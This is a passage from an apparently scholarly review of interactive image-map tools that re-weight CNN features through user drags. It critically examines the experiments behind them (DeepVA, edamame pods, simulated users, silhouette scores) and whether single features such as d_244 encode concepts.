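Explicit clusters also leave much of the ambiguity in place, as Wenskovitch and colleagues themselves point out. A user who drops the bear next to the lion may mean that the bear is a predator, that it is like the lion, or that it is a predator and more like the lion than the fox. As examples, they list eight possible meanings for moving a single animal and eight more for moving a whole cluster. A user who drags one cluster onto another may want to mark them as similar, merge them, or make one a subgroup of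 the other.

The researchers used Pollux, another prototype, to test how much the interpretation matters. Pollux first sorts the items into clusters with a weighted form of k-means, which puts each item in the cluster whose average is closest, and then lays them out with WMDS. The researchers dragged the grizzly bear into the predator cluster, near the lion, three times in practically the same way, and had the program interpret the move differently each time.

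| Interpretation | Most important attributes | Animals that left the predator cluster |
|---|---|---|
| The bear is a predator | Hunter, Domestic, Fierce | Rat, raccoon, weasel |
| The bear is like the lion | Meatteeth, Furry, Fierce | Rat |
| The bear is a predator, more like the lion than the fox | Big, Paws, Hunter | Rat, raccoon, weasel, fox |

No attribute is in the top three in every row. The same was true when Pennsylvania was dragged towards New York on a map of 48 US states based on 35 census variables. Population density was among the most important variables in two of the three cases, but area or the proportion of farmland was in only one.

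This matters for anyone who wants to learn from the weights. With a table of animal attributes, a user can see that the weight on Fierce has gone up and ask whether that was what she meant. With CNN features, she would see d_10 in one case and d_391 in another, and could easily attribute the difference to the network when it came from the program's interpretation of the drag.

Wenskovitch and colleagues set the interpretation themselves before starting Pollux, made the drags and judged the results, so the experiment does not show that a program can tell which meaning the user has in mind. They write that a rigorous study with 20 to 30 participants would give much stronger evidence. They also see a trade-off between precise and simple gestures. Users have to remember the precise ones, such as a double-click to mark the starting point as important, while the simple ones are easy but ambiguous.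 Their suggestions include showing the program's interpretation before it updates the map, so that the user can correct it, and letting her explain in words what she means. In the image system of Liu and colleagues, a language model tries to name the property without being told.

### Sliders and dragging compared

Users can also express an intention with sliders. In a study published in 2018, Andromeda's developers had people without expertise in statistics analyse data with sliders, dragging, or both. The developers concluded that the two methods serve different but complementary purposes in gaining insight.

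The later classroom study by Taylor and colleagues suggests how sliders and dragging differ. Of the 152 students, 42 had only sliders, 40 could only drag, 30 could do both, and 40 could only click on animals to see their values. Each student wrote three observations about the animals before the session and three after it. The words that distinguished the slider group were "weight", "variable" and "increase", while those that distinguished the dragging group were "similar", "away" and "far", which fits the split between variables and animals already described.

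Across their three observations, students mentioned a total of 0.85 attributes on average before the session and 2.06 after it, while the number of animals they mentioned stayed just under five. But the number of attributes also rose in the group that could neither drag nor use sliders, so some of the gain may have come from spending time with the map or answering the same question a second time.

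### From animal tables to photographs

All the participants described so far worked with tables of data. Most were university students, but *Andromeda in the Classroom* describes using the program in an eighth-grade engineering class. There appears to be no published study in which people other than the developers drag photographs into groups while a program re-weights CNN features.

*Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 184 papers on visual tools for machine learning from ten years of a leading visualization conference. About a quarter of the papers involved CNNs. In 60 per cent of all 184, users took concrete actions through the tool, such as adjusting settings or correcting labels. The survey records the kinds of action the papers report, but not how often a tool did what its user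 meant.

The evidence for systems in which users group images comes from the developers' own sessions, as in *DeepVA*, and from simulations, as in the work of Han and colleagues.

Some of the findings from tables should carry over to images. Inverse WMDS ignores unselected items in both cases, so people will probably forget to select pictures just as they forgot the giant panda. The findings about sliders are less certain to apply, because the students could read the names of the attributes.

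Photographs also add an ambiguity that a list of animal names does not have. Two pictures of stags may share antlers, a forest background, a camera angle and lighting. Even if the user selects the right pictures, the program has to infer which of these features she grouped them by.

A simulated user avoids most of these difficulties. It selects every picture it should, always includes pictures that belong apart, and gives every pair exactly the right distance. Simulations can therefore show whether suitable weights exist and whether the program finds them when the input is perfect, but a real user's results may well be worse.

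## What have experiments with re-weighted CNN features found?

The two main sets of experiments with photographs both come from Chris North's group at Virginia Tech. For *DeepVA*, the researchers dragged the pictures themselves and judged the new maps by eye. Han and colleagues did the same with pictures of seed pods and animals, then wrote a program to take the user's place and scored the maps with a formula.

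### Nine sessions, three sets of features

*DeepVA* tested whether a CNN's features suit this kind of map better than older, hand-designed ones. The researchers expected simple features to be good enough for a simple concept such as green ground, but not for "deer", let alone "deer with antlers". They tried each of three concepts with each of three sets of features, for nine sessions in all.

Every session used 100 photographs from STL-10, a public collection of small pictures (96 by 96 pixels) in ten classes. For "ground", half of the pictures showed green ground and half showed blue sky or sea, so colour alone is almost enough to tell them apart. For "deer", half showed deer and half showed birds. The researchers chose birds because they also appear among trees, which made the background less useful for telling the two apart. They wanted to avoid a known problem in which a model that seems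 to recognise wolves is really recognising snow. For "antlers", all 100 pictures showed deer, 50 with antlers and 50 without. This was meant to be the hardest concept, since antlers look much like the branches behind them.

The simplest set of features was a colour histogram, which records how much of each shade of red, green and blue a picture contains but not where. The next was SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), a hand-designed method that describes small patches around distinctive points in a picture. The last was the output of ResNet-18. The researchers reduced the first two sets to 512 features each to match the third.

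In each session, they dragged pictures and moved sliders until the rest of the collection matched the concept or they gave up. Each picture or slider they moved counted as one interaction.

| Concept | Colour histogram | SIFT | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Completed | Mostly completed, over 30 interactions | Completed |
| Deer | Not completed | Mostly completed, over 30 interactions | Completed |
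| Antlers | Not completed | Not completed | Completed |

ResNet-18 needed the fewest interactions for every concept. Even antlers needed fewer with ResNet-18 than the easier concepts did with the other features. The researchers were somewhat surprised that ResNet-18 also did best on "ground", where they had expected its advantage to matter least. SIFT did worse than the colour histogram on "ground", probably because SIFT describes patterns of light and dark and ignores colour.

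### The same six drags with different features

Each of the three deer sessions began with three deer dragged to one side and three other pictures to the other, so comparing the sessions shows where these differences come from.

In the ResNet-18 session described earlier, a single update raised the weights of d_10, d_391 and d_511 and produced one cluster of deer and one of birds.

With SIFT, deer and birds were scattered across the first map. After the update, the deer gathered in the middle, but some birds were mixed in with them. The researchers dragged six more pictures, which improved the cluster but left a few birds in it, mostly ones sitting in trees. They attributed this to antlers and branches looking alike in small patches. When they tried the sliders, several SIFT features together helped to group the deer, but no single feature did. They continued until the boundary was clear.

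With the colour histogram, the first two maps arranged the pictures by colour. Six more drags made the map worse, putting almost all the pictures in one heap. Many further interactions did not improve it, and the researchers gave up.

So the features matter a great deal. It is harder to tell how much the re-weighting matters, because with ResNet-18 the equal-weights map had already separated the deer from the birds. Dragging made the map tidier and produced a short list of features to look at.

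The antler session should be a better test, since both halves of the collection are deer. But it is one of the six sessions that *DeepVA* does not describe step by step. The paper shows the final map but doesn't describe the map before the first drag or how it changed between updates.

In the sessions with ResNet-18, the researchers used the sliders to match each concept to one feature: d_184 to ground, d_10 to deer and d_244 to antlers. For d_244, they also selected the nine deer with the highest values and the nine with the lowest, and found antlers in the high group. This may not be enough to show that d_244 encodes antlers.

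The researchers were the only users. They knew which features were in use and which they expected to work best, chose which pictures to drag, and decided when a map was good enough and when to stop trying. They also ran only one session for each combination. A small difference in the number of interactions would therefore mean little. But the broad ranking of the three sets of features is probably right, because it seems unlikely that enthusiasm alone could turn a map sorted by colour into one that groups deer together.

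The pictures also favoured the network. STL-10's labelled photographs come from ImageNet, so they are close in kind to ResNet-18's training pictures.

### Sixty pods, two ways of sorting

Edamame pods are further from ImageNet's usual subjects. Han and colleagues used 60 photographs of them from collaborators in plant science, 20 each of pods that were ready to harvest, late to harvest, or diseased. This time the equal-weights map did not separate the three groups. The researchers dragged a few photographs from each group to a separate place on the map, then updated it. The updated map had three main clusters, which largely matched the plant scientists' labels.

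This is better evidence for re-weighting than the deer session, because the groups appeared only after the drag. The information about maturity must have been in the 512 features from the start, but with equal weights, other differences between the pods obscured it.

The researchers then sorted the same pods by number of seeds. Nobody had taken the photographs to study seed number, and the plant scientists noticed only while browsing the collection that the pods had one, two or three seeds. Buyers tend to judge quality by this number. The researchers again dragged some of the pods into three groups, one for each number of seeds.

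On the new map, the pods formed something closer to a line, from one seed to three, instead of three clusters. This is arguably better for a quantity that can be counted, because it puts the two-seed pods between the one-seed and three-seed pods.

Two of the three-seed pods were grouped with the two-seed pods. To find out why, Han and colleagues looked at saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that contributed most to a result. They concluded that a pod of this kind either had a disease spot that dominated the picture or lacked the obvious outline of three seeds. If the saliency maps are accurate about the spot, the mistake would be expected with this method, because a single feature may respond to both the bulge of a seed and a dark blemish, and a weight can only strengthen or weaken both responses together.

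Two earlier papers also used edamame pods as their example. In *Interactive Deep Learning for Exploratory Sorting of Plant Images by Visual Phenotypes*, Han, Prabhu and colleagues regrouped pods by maturity and disease. In *Explainable Interactive Projections for Image Data*, Han, Faust and colleagues used the maturity grouping to demonstrate the method. The three papers share several authors and much of the same demonstration, so they amount to one success rather than three.

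### Horses with and without people

In another scenario, Han and colleagues used photographs of five animals (horses, geese, sharks, snakes and eagles), with five or six pictures of each. The equal-weights map put animals of the same kind close together. The researchers then noticed that some pictures also had people in them. To separate these from the rest, they dragged pictures of a horse with a person away from pictures of a horse alone.

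On the new map, the pictures with people were together at the top and the others were further down. Animals of the same kind were still near one another. So the new weights added a second distinction without losing the first, which is useful for sorting pictures.

The researchers sensibly dragged only pictures with horses in them, so the kind of animal could not explain the difference between the two groups. But a horse with a person near it is also more likely to have a saddle or bridle, or to be standing in a yard rather than a field. The map would look much the same if the weights had picked up any of these instead. The experiment also used fewer than 30 photographs, which left few undragged ones to test the grouping on.

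Han and colleagues also tried to separate these animals by whether their mouths were open or closed. They considered the result a success, but the distinction later became the standard example of a concept that re-weighting handles badly.

### A program that plays the user

Sessions like these show that re-weighting can work, but not how often it works or how many pictures a user has to move. To measure both, Han and colleagues replaced the user with a program, an idea they took from *DeepSI* (2023), a related system for sorting text documents.

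Every image in the collection must already have a class label. The program draws the first map with equal weights and picks the same number of images at random from each class. It then gives inverse WMDS a distance of 0 between images in the same class and √2 between images in different classes, and scores the new map of the whole collection. The researchers repeated this many times with different numbers of images per class.

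In *DeepSI*, the simulated user is supposed to move items with different labels as far apart as the map allows. The choice of √2 makes sense because that is the length of the diagonal on a square map with sides of length 1.

### The adjusted silhouette score

The score is a variant of the silhouette score, a common measure of how well a set of points falls into clusters. For each image $i$, the program computes two averages from the map. The first, $a_i$, is the average distance to the other images of its own class. The second, $b_i$, is the average distance to the images of the nearest other class. The image's silhouette is

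$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

and the score of the map is the average over all images. It ranges from −1 to 1. If an image is on average 1 unit from its own class and 2 units from the nearest other class, its silhouette is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. If both distances are the same, it is 0, and the classes overlap. A negative value means that the image is closer to another class than to its own.

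Han and colleagues took 0.5 as the ideal value of this score, rather than the usual 1, because very tight clusters would hide differences within a class. Diseased pods, for example, can also be ready or late to harvest, and a user may want to see that in how they spread out. The researchers then doubled the score so that the ideal became 1. They regard a map with a lower adjusted score as too diffuse and one with a higher score as too clustered.

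Doubling the score keeps maps in the same order but makes the numbers easy to misread. The adjusted score can go up to 2, so 0.9 is close to the researchers' target but well below the maximum. Readers need to halve the adjusted score before comparing it with ordinary silhouette scores from other work.

The simulated user's target also differs from the researchers' ideal. The simulated user puts images of the same class exactly on top of one another. Doing this for the whole collection would give the map an adjusted score of 2, which the researchers would consider too clustered.

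### Results with 300 animals

The larger of the two simulations used 300 photographs, 60 of each of the same five animals, and the task was to separate the animals by kind. The score rose steadily as the simulated user moved more images per class, but the gains became marginal beyond about five to ten. In one example, the simulated user moved five images per class, 25 in total, and the new map of all 300 had an adjusted score of 0.91 (0.455 before doubling).

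At face value, this is a good result for little work, since a person could drag 25 pictures in a few minutes and get a map on which the typical image is nearly twice as far from the nearest other class as from its own. But the score of 0.91 comes from a single example chosen to illustrate the method, and three features of the set-up make it hard to tell how much of that score is due to the re-weighting.

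Han and colleagues describe the task as organising the images from a random layout, but the simulation starts from an equal-weights map. In the horse scenario, such a map had already put animals of the same kind together. This is to be expected, because ImageNet's 1,000 categories include geese, bald eagles, sorrel horses and several kinds of shark and snake, so training had already adjusted ResNet-18's filters to tell these animals apart. The simulation should therefore be judged by how far the score rose above that of the equal-weights map, but the researchers do not discuss this increase.

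Results with text suggest that the starting features matter a lot. *DeepSI* includes a comparison system that re-weights the 768 features of BERT, a language model, without changing the model. Its researchers loaded 62 articles on risk factors for COVID-19 and dragged three articles on each of four risk factors into the four corners of the map. The four groups still overlapped after the update, and further drags didn't help. The same method worked when they used only two of the groups.

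They also ran simulations to measure how often an item's five nearest neighbours on the map predicted its label correctly. Re-weighting raised this accuracy only slightly for film reviews with two labels, to less than 80 per cent, and made no noticeable difference in tasks with three and four labels. The clear separation of five animal classes is impressive by comparison. The most likely reason for the difference is that ResNet-18 was trained on labels that named these same animals, while BERT was not trained to sort articles by risk factor.

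The scoring is also a little generous because it covers the whole collection, including the images the program has just moved, whose distances the new weights were chosen to fit. Moved images make up one in twelve of the collection when five are moved per class, and one in six when ten are moved. Part of the rise in the score may therefore come from the growing share of images on which success is easier. Scoring only the unmoved images would have ruled this out.

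### Five equal distances don't fit on a flat map

The remaining problem is geometrical. The simulated user sets every pair of the five classes √2 apart, but a flat map has room for only three groups at equal distances from each other. A fourth group would have to sit outside the plane of the first three, and five equally distant groups need four dimensions.

A person who wanted to keep the five animals apart might instead arrange them in a regular pentagon. Each pile then has two neighbours and two other piles about 1.6 times as far away. If she sizes the pentagon so that all the distances are as close as possible to √2 (about 1.41), neighbouring piles are about 1.02 apart and the others about 1.66.

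Inverse WMDS would treat these differences as meaningful. If the user put the sharks next to the snakes and across from the eagles, the program would look for weights that make sharks more like snakes than like eagles, even though she chose those positions arbitrarily. A different order around the pentagon could produce different weights.

The simulated user avoids this because it never places anything on a map, and the space of 512 features can hold five equally distant classes. The program therefore receives a cleaner signal than any real drag could give, with all five classes equally far apart. The result for the 300 animals shows how re-weighting performs with that signal, and it probably overstates how well the method would work with real drags, though by how much is unclear. Han and colleagues could have measured the difference by placing the five classes on a flat map and computing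 the distances from their positions.

This also limits how far a user can rely on the estimate of five to ten images per class. By moving 25 images, the simulated user supplies 300 exact distances, 250 of them between images of different classes. A real user would supply just as many, but many of them would reflect the accidental pattern of the pentagon.

### Switching the pods from seeds to maturity

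The second simulation escapes this objection, because it had only three classes. The program first arranged edamame pods by their number of seeds, then moved pods into three groups by maturity. Three groups can be √2 apart on a flat map, so a careful person could have made nearly the same arrangement by hand. (The same is true of any task with two classes. Lin and colleagues later used this kind of simulated user and the same score for open and closed mouths, where re-weighting struggled to get above 0.3.)

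As the number of moved pods grew, Han and colleagues separately scored how well the map grouped the pods by seeds and by maturity. They report that the system quickly learned the new feature and began to rearrange the pods accordingly.

This result fits the session in which the researchers sorted 60 pods by hand, and it is the best evidence so far that re-weighting can bring out a grouping that equal weights do not show. It is weaker evidence about switching between groupings than the description suggests. The system has no memory of earlier groupings, so the arrangement by seeds did little to hinder it. The simulation mostly tests how well the system can sort pods by maturity, regardless of the previous arrangement.

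Including the moved images in the score is a larger concern for the pods than it was for the animals. If the simulation used the same 60 pods as the scenarios, moving five per class would move a quarter of the collection, and moving ten would move half. Much of a rise in the score could then come from the moved pods themselves.

Both simulations measure only how well a map separates classes. *NeuralSI* (2024), another text system with a simulated user, acknowledges that the method "can only measure the performance of SI systems in clustering tasks" (SI stands for semantic interaction). But Han and colleagues write that their map is meant to show the continuous relationships between images, not to cluster them. Their line of pods from one seed to three is a good example. The silhouette score would miss this order because it compares each pod only with its own class and the nearest other class,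 so a line with the one-seed pods between the two-seed and three-seed pods could score just as well.

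## Does a high weight show that a feature encodes the user's concept?

*DeepVA* bases its claim that d_244 stands for antlers on two tests from the antler session. The first was the order in which the deer lined up with the d_244 slider at its maximum. The second was a comparison of the nine deer with the highest values and the nine with the lowest, from which the researchers concluded that large values "imply the presence of antlers". All 100 pictures showed deer, so d_244 could not simply have been a feature for deer.

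The results of both tests, the order along the line and the two sets of nine, depend only on the values of d_244 in the pictures, not on the weights that dragging produced. They would be the same even if inverse WMDS had raised d_244's weight for a bad reason. *DeepVA* also suggests that single features might often match concepts because ImageNet's labels cover many kinds of categories at different levels, so training should produce features at different levels too.

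This is stronger evidence that d_244 encodes the user's concept than a high weight alone would be. But other features might have fitted the same drags equally well, and d_244 might respond to something else that stags have and hinds lack.

### Fifteen distances for 512 weights

In *DeepVA*'s formula, the square of a distance is a simple weighted sum. Weights that reproduced the user's arrangement exactly would therefore satisfy one equation for each pair of moved images:

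$$\sum_{k=1}^{512} w_k \,(x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2 = \lVert y_i^* - y_j^* \rVert^2$$

The weights are the only unknowns, and six moved images give 15 equations for 512 of them. If one set of positive weights solves these equations, many other sets do too, because 497 of the weights can vary within limits while the other 15 adjust to compensate.

A user has to move 33 images before the distances outnumber the weights, because 32 images form 496 pairs and 33 form 528. But all 528 distances follow from the positions of the 33 images on a flat map, which amount to 66 coordinates. Three of these only fix where the whole arrangement lies and how it is turned, so the user freely chooses only 63 numbers.

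Whether an exact fit exists depends partly on how tightly the user packs her groups. Suppose she places three photographs of stags almost on top of one another. Two photographs rarely have exactly the same value for any feature, so nearly every feature with a positive weight adds distance between the stags. Weights can't be negative, so no other feature can cancel this distance. If the stags are close enough together, no set of weights can match the layout, and the best fit gives most features a weight of zero. The few features with positive weights vary little within each group and a lot between groups.

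With 15 distances, at most 14 features have a weight above zero at this best fit, barring coincidences in the values. Each feature contributes a list of 15 squared differences, and the lists of the features with weights above zero must all lie in one flat slice through 15-dimensional space, which can contain at most 14 independent lists. The best fit is then usually unique for these six pictures, but if the user swaps one stag for another, different features may have weights above zero.

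A short list of strong features is therefore weak evidence that the network encodes the user's concept in only a few features. Arranging almost any six pictures in tight piles would produce such a list, even if the network spread the concept thinly over hundreds of features.

With looser groups, an exact fit may exist, and then the resulting weights depend on the solver. A gradient search that starts from equal weights tends to stop near them, with modest changes spread over many features. Observable's program changes one feature at a time, so it may give more weight to whichever helpful features it raises first. If a search stops early, its result also partly reflects its starting point. *DeepVA* gives no details of its solver beyond a reference to Andromeda, so it is unclear how much the solver contributed to the increased weights of d_10, d_391 and d_511 in the deer session.

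### A third feature for the four photographs

The earlier example with four photographs shows what this can mean for a picture that the user has not moved. Suppose the network has a third feature, for snow, and both stags happen to be standing in snow while the hinds are not. With the features in the order antlers, forest, snow, the photographs are now

- A = (1, 1, 1)
- B = (1, 0, 1)
- C = (0, 1, 0)
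- D = (0, 0, 0)

The snow feature has the same value as the antlers feature in all four images. The user again puts A on B and C on D, with one unit between the piles. The weights (1, 0, 0) reproduce this layout exactly, but so do (0, 0, 1) and any other split of the weight between antlers and snow.

A fifth photograph, E = (1, 0, 0), shows a stag in a meadow without snow.

| Weights | Error on A, B, C and D | Distance from E to the stags | Distance from E to the hinds |
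|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Both sets of weights fit the user's drags perfectly, but the first puts E with the stags and the second puts it with the hinds. A gradient search from equal weights would end at the last row, because the two features affect the mismatch in the same way at every step. The user would see two sliders rise together, and she could not tell from the four pictures she moved which one she wanted.

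If she drags E onto the stags and updates again, only (1, 0, 0) still fits. Ten more stags in snow would have added 85 distances without breaking the tie. So the variety of the pictures she moves can matter more than their number.

### What else stags have in common

In real photographs, two features rarely match as perfectly as this, but even a loose connection can mislead. Stags tend to have thicker necks than hinds. Most shed their antlers in late winter or spring and grow new ones over the summer, so pictures of full antlers are more likely to show autumn colours and bare trees. Photographers may also zoom in on the head of a stag with impressive antlers.

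*DeepVA* doesn't mention matching the deer with and without antlers for season, background or distance from the camera.

If the first six pictures share something by chance, like the snow, the user can correct for it by dragging more pictures. This doesn't work for a pattern that runs through the whole collection, because there may be no stag in green summer woodland to drag. The network's training pictures may have had the same pattern. One feature may then respond to both antlers and bare branches, and the user would need unusual pictures to notice.

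### What the line of deer shows

Any dominant feature produces a line, and the distance formula shows why. For a single feature $m$, the squared distance splits into two parts:

$$D_w(x_i, x_j)^2 = w_m (x_{im} - x_{jm})^2 + \sum_{k \neq m} w_k (x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2$$

As $w_m$ grows and the other weights stay fixed, the weighted feature's term dominates the other terms in the distance between any two images with different values of that feature. The distance approaches $\sqrt{w_m}\,\lvert x_{im} - x_{jm} \rvert$, which is the distance between two points on a line, so the map must also approach a line. If someone added a column of random numbers to the feature vectors and gave it a dominant weight, the deer images would line up just as neatly.

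A feature dominates the distance only if its weight is far above the rest. If the features are on the same scale and the other 511 each have a weight of 1, d_244 contributes only about 16 per cent of the average squared distance at a weight of 100. It would need a weight of about 4,600 to contribute 90 per cent. Unless *DeepVA*'s sliders have a very long range, the clear line suggests that most of the other weights were already close to zero.

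The evidence about d_244 therefore comes from the order of the deer. An order by antler size is more informative than two separate groups, because a feature for snow would not be expected to place large antlers beyond small ones. A feature for thick necks might still produce this order, since older stags tend to have both thicker necks and larger antlers. The researchers also judged the order by eye. A fairer test would be to have someone who has not seen the map rank the deer by antler size, and then compare the two orders.

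### Nine pictures at each end

Nine antlered deer at the top of a ranking may also be weaker evidence than they seem. Half of the 100 deer had antlers, so a feature unrelated to antlers has about a 1 in 760 chance of ranking nine antlered deer highest. But ResNet-18 has 512 features. If they varied independently, there would be roughly an even chance that at least one unrelated feature produced this result. *DeepVA* picked d_244 using the same collection in which it then ranked the deer, though it didn't search all 512 features for the best top nine.

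If none of the nine lowest pictures shows antlers, the chance that any of 512 unrelated features would do as well at both the high and low ends falls to about 1 in 460. Luck is then a poor explanation, but the feature could still encode something that appears alongside antlers, such as thick necks or autumn woods.

Many studies of networks look only at the pictures that activate a unit most strongly (a unit is one channel or other single output, such as d_244). *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 measures of how well a proposed concept matches a unit. One of its examples is a unit that responds only to dogs and cats. If the score is the share of top pictures that show the concept, both "pet" and "animal" get a perfect score, because the top pictures don't include the bears and flamingos that the unit ignores.

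Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. They took the pictures correctly labelled with a concept, then randomly removed half of the labels or added as many wrong ones. A sound measure should give a lower score after either change. The share of top pictures never fell when they added wrong labels. Ordinary correlation, computed over all the pictures, fell in more than 99 per cent of cases in both tests. It was also the best at identifying the right concept for units whose function was already known.

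*DeepVA* could have used this measure with almost no extra work. Its researchers had already sorted the 100 deer into those with and without antlers, so they only needed to correlate these labels with d_244 across all 100, including the 82 in the middle of the ranking. Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend testing a label on data other than the data that suggested it, which here would mean a new set of deer.

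### One feature or many

*DeepVA*'s approach makes sense only if individual features are worth looking at. Mathematically, they aren't special, because rotating the space of feature vectors could replace each feature with a mixture of all 512 without losing any information. Every unweighted distance and the equal-weights map would stay the same, but each slider would control a mixture of the original features.

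*Network Dissection* (2017) tested whether individual units are more meaningful than other directions in the feature space. The researchers trained AlexNet, an early CNN, on photographs of places and counted how many distinct visual concepts matched a unit in its last convolutional layer. They then rotated the features by increasing amounts and counted again. If all directions were equally meaningful, the count should have stayed about the same. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the work, reports that rotation significantly reduced the count in both networks tested. Training seems to favour individual units that people can interpret, even though a rotated network could compute the same results.

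This supports *DeepVA*'s aim of finding single features for concepts, but it doesn't mean every concept has one. Fong and Vedaldi found in *Net2Vec* (2018) that encoding most concepts took several filters, and that one filter often helped encode several concepts.

A common explanation for this mixing is superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this as a network representing more properties than it has units by giving each property a direction almost at right angles to the others. Each unit then contributes to many directions. According to the paper, units can also become mixed for other reasons, such as the directions being rotated relative to the units. In either case, antlers could correspond to small contributions from many of the 512 features, with d_244 only the largest.

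Recent tests on CNNs show both good matches and a lot of overlap. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene and had a program propose a label for each of 64 units. They collected up to 100 new pictures per label from Google Images, and 32 units responded to at least 80 per cent of the pictures tested. In a second check on held-back pictures, 29 of those 32 responded significantly more strongly to their own label than to others.

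The "crosswalk" unit fits its label well, with a median response of 3.20 to crosswalks and zero to other pictures. The "fence" unit had a median of 3.07 for fences but 1.61 for everything else. Six units had the label "snowy mountain", so a high weight on one of them would not mean that only that unit represents snowy mountains. Another unit had the label "pillow, ceiling fan", which may just describe bedrooms.

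A narrow collection can hide this kind of mixing. If d_244 responded to antlers, violins and coral, a map of 100 deer would show only the antlers. d_244 would rise with antlers among these deer without standing for antlers in the network. The user can check by computing d_244 for thousands of varied pictures and looking at some with high, middle and low values. She may also find a concept without an obvious name, a kind that researchers have barely explored, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

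A researcher can try to separate mixed units. One method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each feature vector from a few entries in a long list of directions. Ideally, each direction matches one concept. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes splitting a unit into parts according to which units in the previous layer caused its response. The parts add up exactly to the original unit, so the network's results don't change.

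Bağcı and colleagues compared the methods on DINOv2, a more recent image model that is not a CNN. They scored how alike each unit's top pictures are. The original units scored 36, the parts produced by DUNE scored 65, and most of the sparse autoencoders scored between 48 and 57. Replacing the original features with these autoencoders' reconstructions lowered classification accuracy by one to three percentage points. When the researchers repeated the procedure on the same data, DUNE's parts were 92 per cent similar from run to run, against 87 per cent for an autoencoder designed to be stable, so even purpose-built features depend somewhat on the run.

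A user could give such features to inverse WMDS in place of the original 512, and a high weight would probably be easier to interpret, but the weights would be harder to determine. The comparison used eight times as many new features as original ones. For ResNet-18 that would mean 4,096 weights, and the user would have to move 92 images before the pairwise distances between them outnumbered the weights. DUNE also doesn't yet apply directly to ResNet-18's last layers, because it covers only linear layers and 1×1 filters.

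### Weights fitted to thousands of judgments

Psychologists have fitted weights to CNN features with far more data than a user provides by dragging a few images. In *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) used six sets of 120 photographs. They collected ten similarity ratings from people online for each of the 7,140 pairs in a set, then looked for weights that would make similarities computed from a network's features match the average ratings.

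Peterson and colleagues' best network, VGG, supplied 4,096 features, so there were more ratings than weights. They still considered overfitting a risk and added a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Among sets of weights that fit equally well, the penalty selects the one with the smallest sum of squares. In the example with antlers and snow, it would split the weight evenly between the two.

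They also tested the weights in two ways. In the first test, they held back some pairs, but the pictures in those pairs could still appear in the pairs used for fitting. In the second, no picture appeared in both the held-back pairs and the pairs used for fitting. The table gives the share of the variation in human ratings that the features accounted for.

| Pictures | Original features | New weights, unseen pairs | New weights, unseen pictures |
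|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Various | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

Re-weighting helped with unseen pictures in every set, so the features contain information about human similarity judgments that equal weights obscure. But much of the apparent gain depended on having seen the pictures before. For furniture, it fell from 0.48 to 0.16 when the pictures were unseen. Peterson and colleagues also shuffled the feature data so that they no longer matched the right pairs, and the share never exceeded 0.01. This control rules out fitting pure noise, but it didn't show the difference between unseen pairs and unseen pictures.

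Weights learned from one set of images also worked poorly on other sets. Weights learned from fruits accounted for 0.14 of the variation for animals, compared with 0.58 for the original features. Weights learned from five sets together did much better on the sixth, at 0.53 to 0.63, though for animals this was still below the original features. According to Peterson and colleagues, weights from a single set probably transfer poorly because one kind of picture provides information about only a small subset of the features.

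In *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2024) used the same pictures to study individual channels. They removed each of the 512 channels in VGG-16's last convolutional layer in turn and measured how much the match with human ratings changed. Keeping only the more useful channels improved predictions for unseen pairs in all six sets. But removing one channel from one picture at a time had little effect, and the average change in the correlation rarely exceeded 0.001. Channels that were important for fruits were often important for vegetables too, but most other pairs of sets shared few important channels.

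That doesn't contradict *DeepVA*. People who rate how similar two animals are consider many properties, while a user who sorts deer by antlers considers only one, so a single feature could matter much more for the sorting. It does suggest that a feature's importance depends on the task and the set of pictures as much as on the feature itself. *Extracting low-dimensional psychological representations from convolutional neural networks* (2020) compresses the network's features, about a thousand or more, into a few new dimensions that predict human judgments, and interprets those dimensions instead of the individual features.

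*Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) is the study closest to dragging pictures on a map. It uses arrangements by eight people, who each had 45 minutes to place the same 100 pictures inside a circle, with similar ones close together. For each person, the researchers fitted 1,792 weights to the distances between 80 of the pictures, penalizing departures from 1. They tested the weights on the 190 distances between the remaining 20 pictures and repeated the process with different divisions of the pictures.

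The average correlation with a person's own arrangement rose from 0.245 to 0.314, and it rose for all eight people. So weights learned from real arrangements can carry over to new pictures. The gain is modest, though, even with 3,160 distances per fit and features from DreamSim, a model already tuned to human judgments of similarity. A clear grouping such as antlers should be easier to learn than someone's overall sense of similarity, but it would have to be learned from only 15 distances.

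### Checks a user can run

The simplest check uses only the pictures the user has not moved. She labels them before the update, then sees whether the new map separates the labelled groups better than the equal-weights map did. To check a single feature, such as d_244, she can compute its correlation with the labels over the same pictures.

This test needs pictures without the concept as well as pictures with it. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) used 50 pictures of each of 1,000 visual concepts to mark out the region that each concept occupies in a model's representation. In CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, these regions contained about 94 per cent of new pictures of the same concept, but judging by the average scores, they also contained roughly three quarters of the pictures without it. Similarly, a user who sees that all the stags she didn't move have landed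 near the ones she did move still has to check where the hinds landed.

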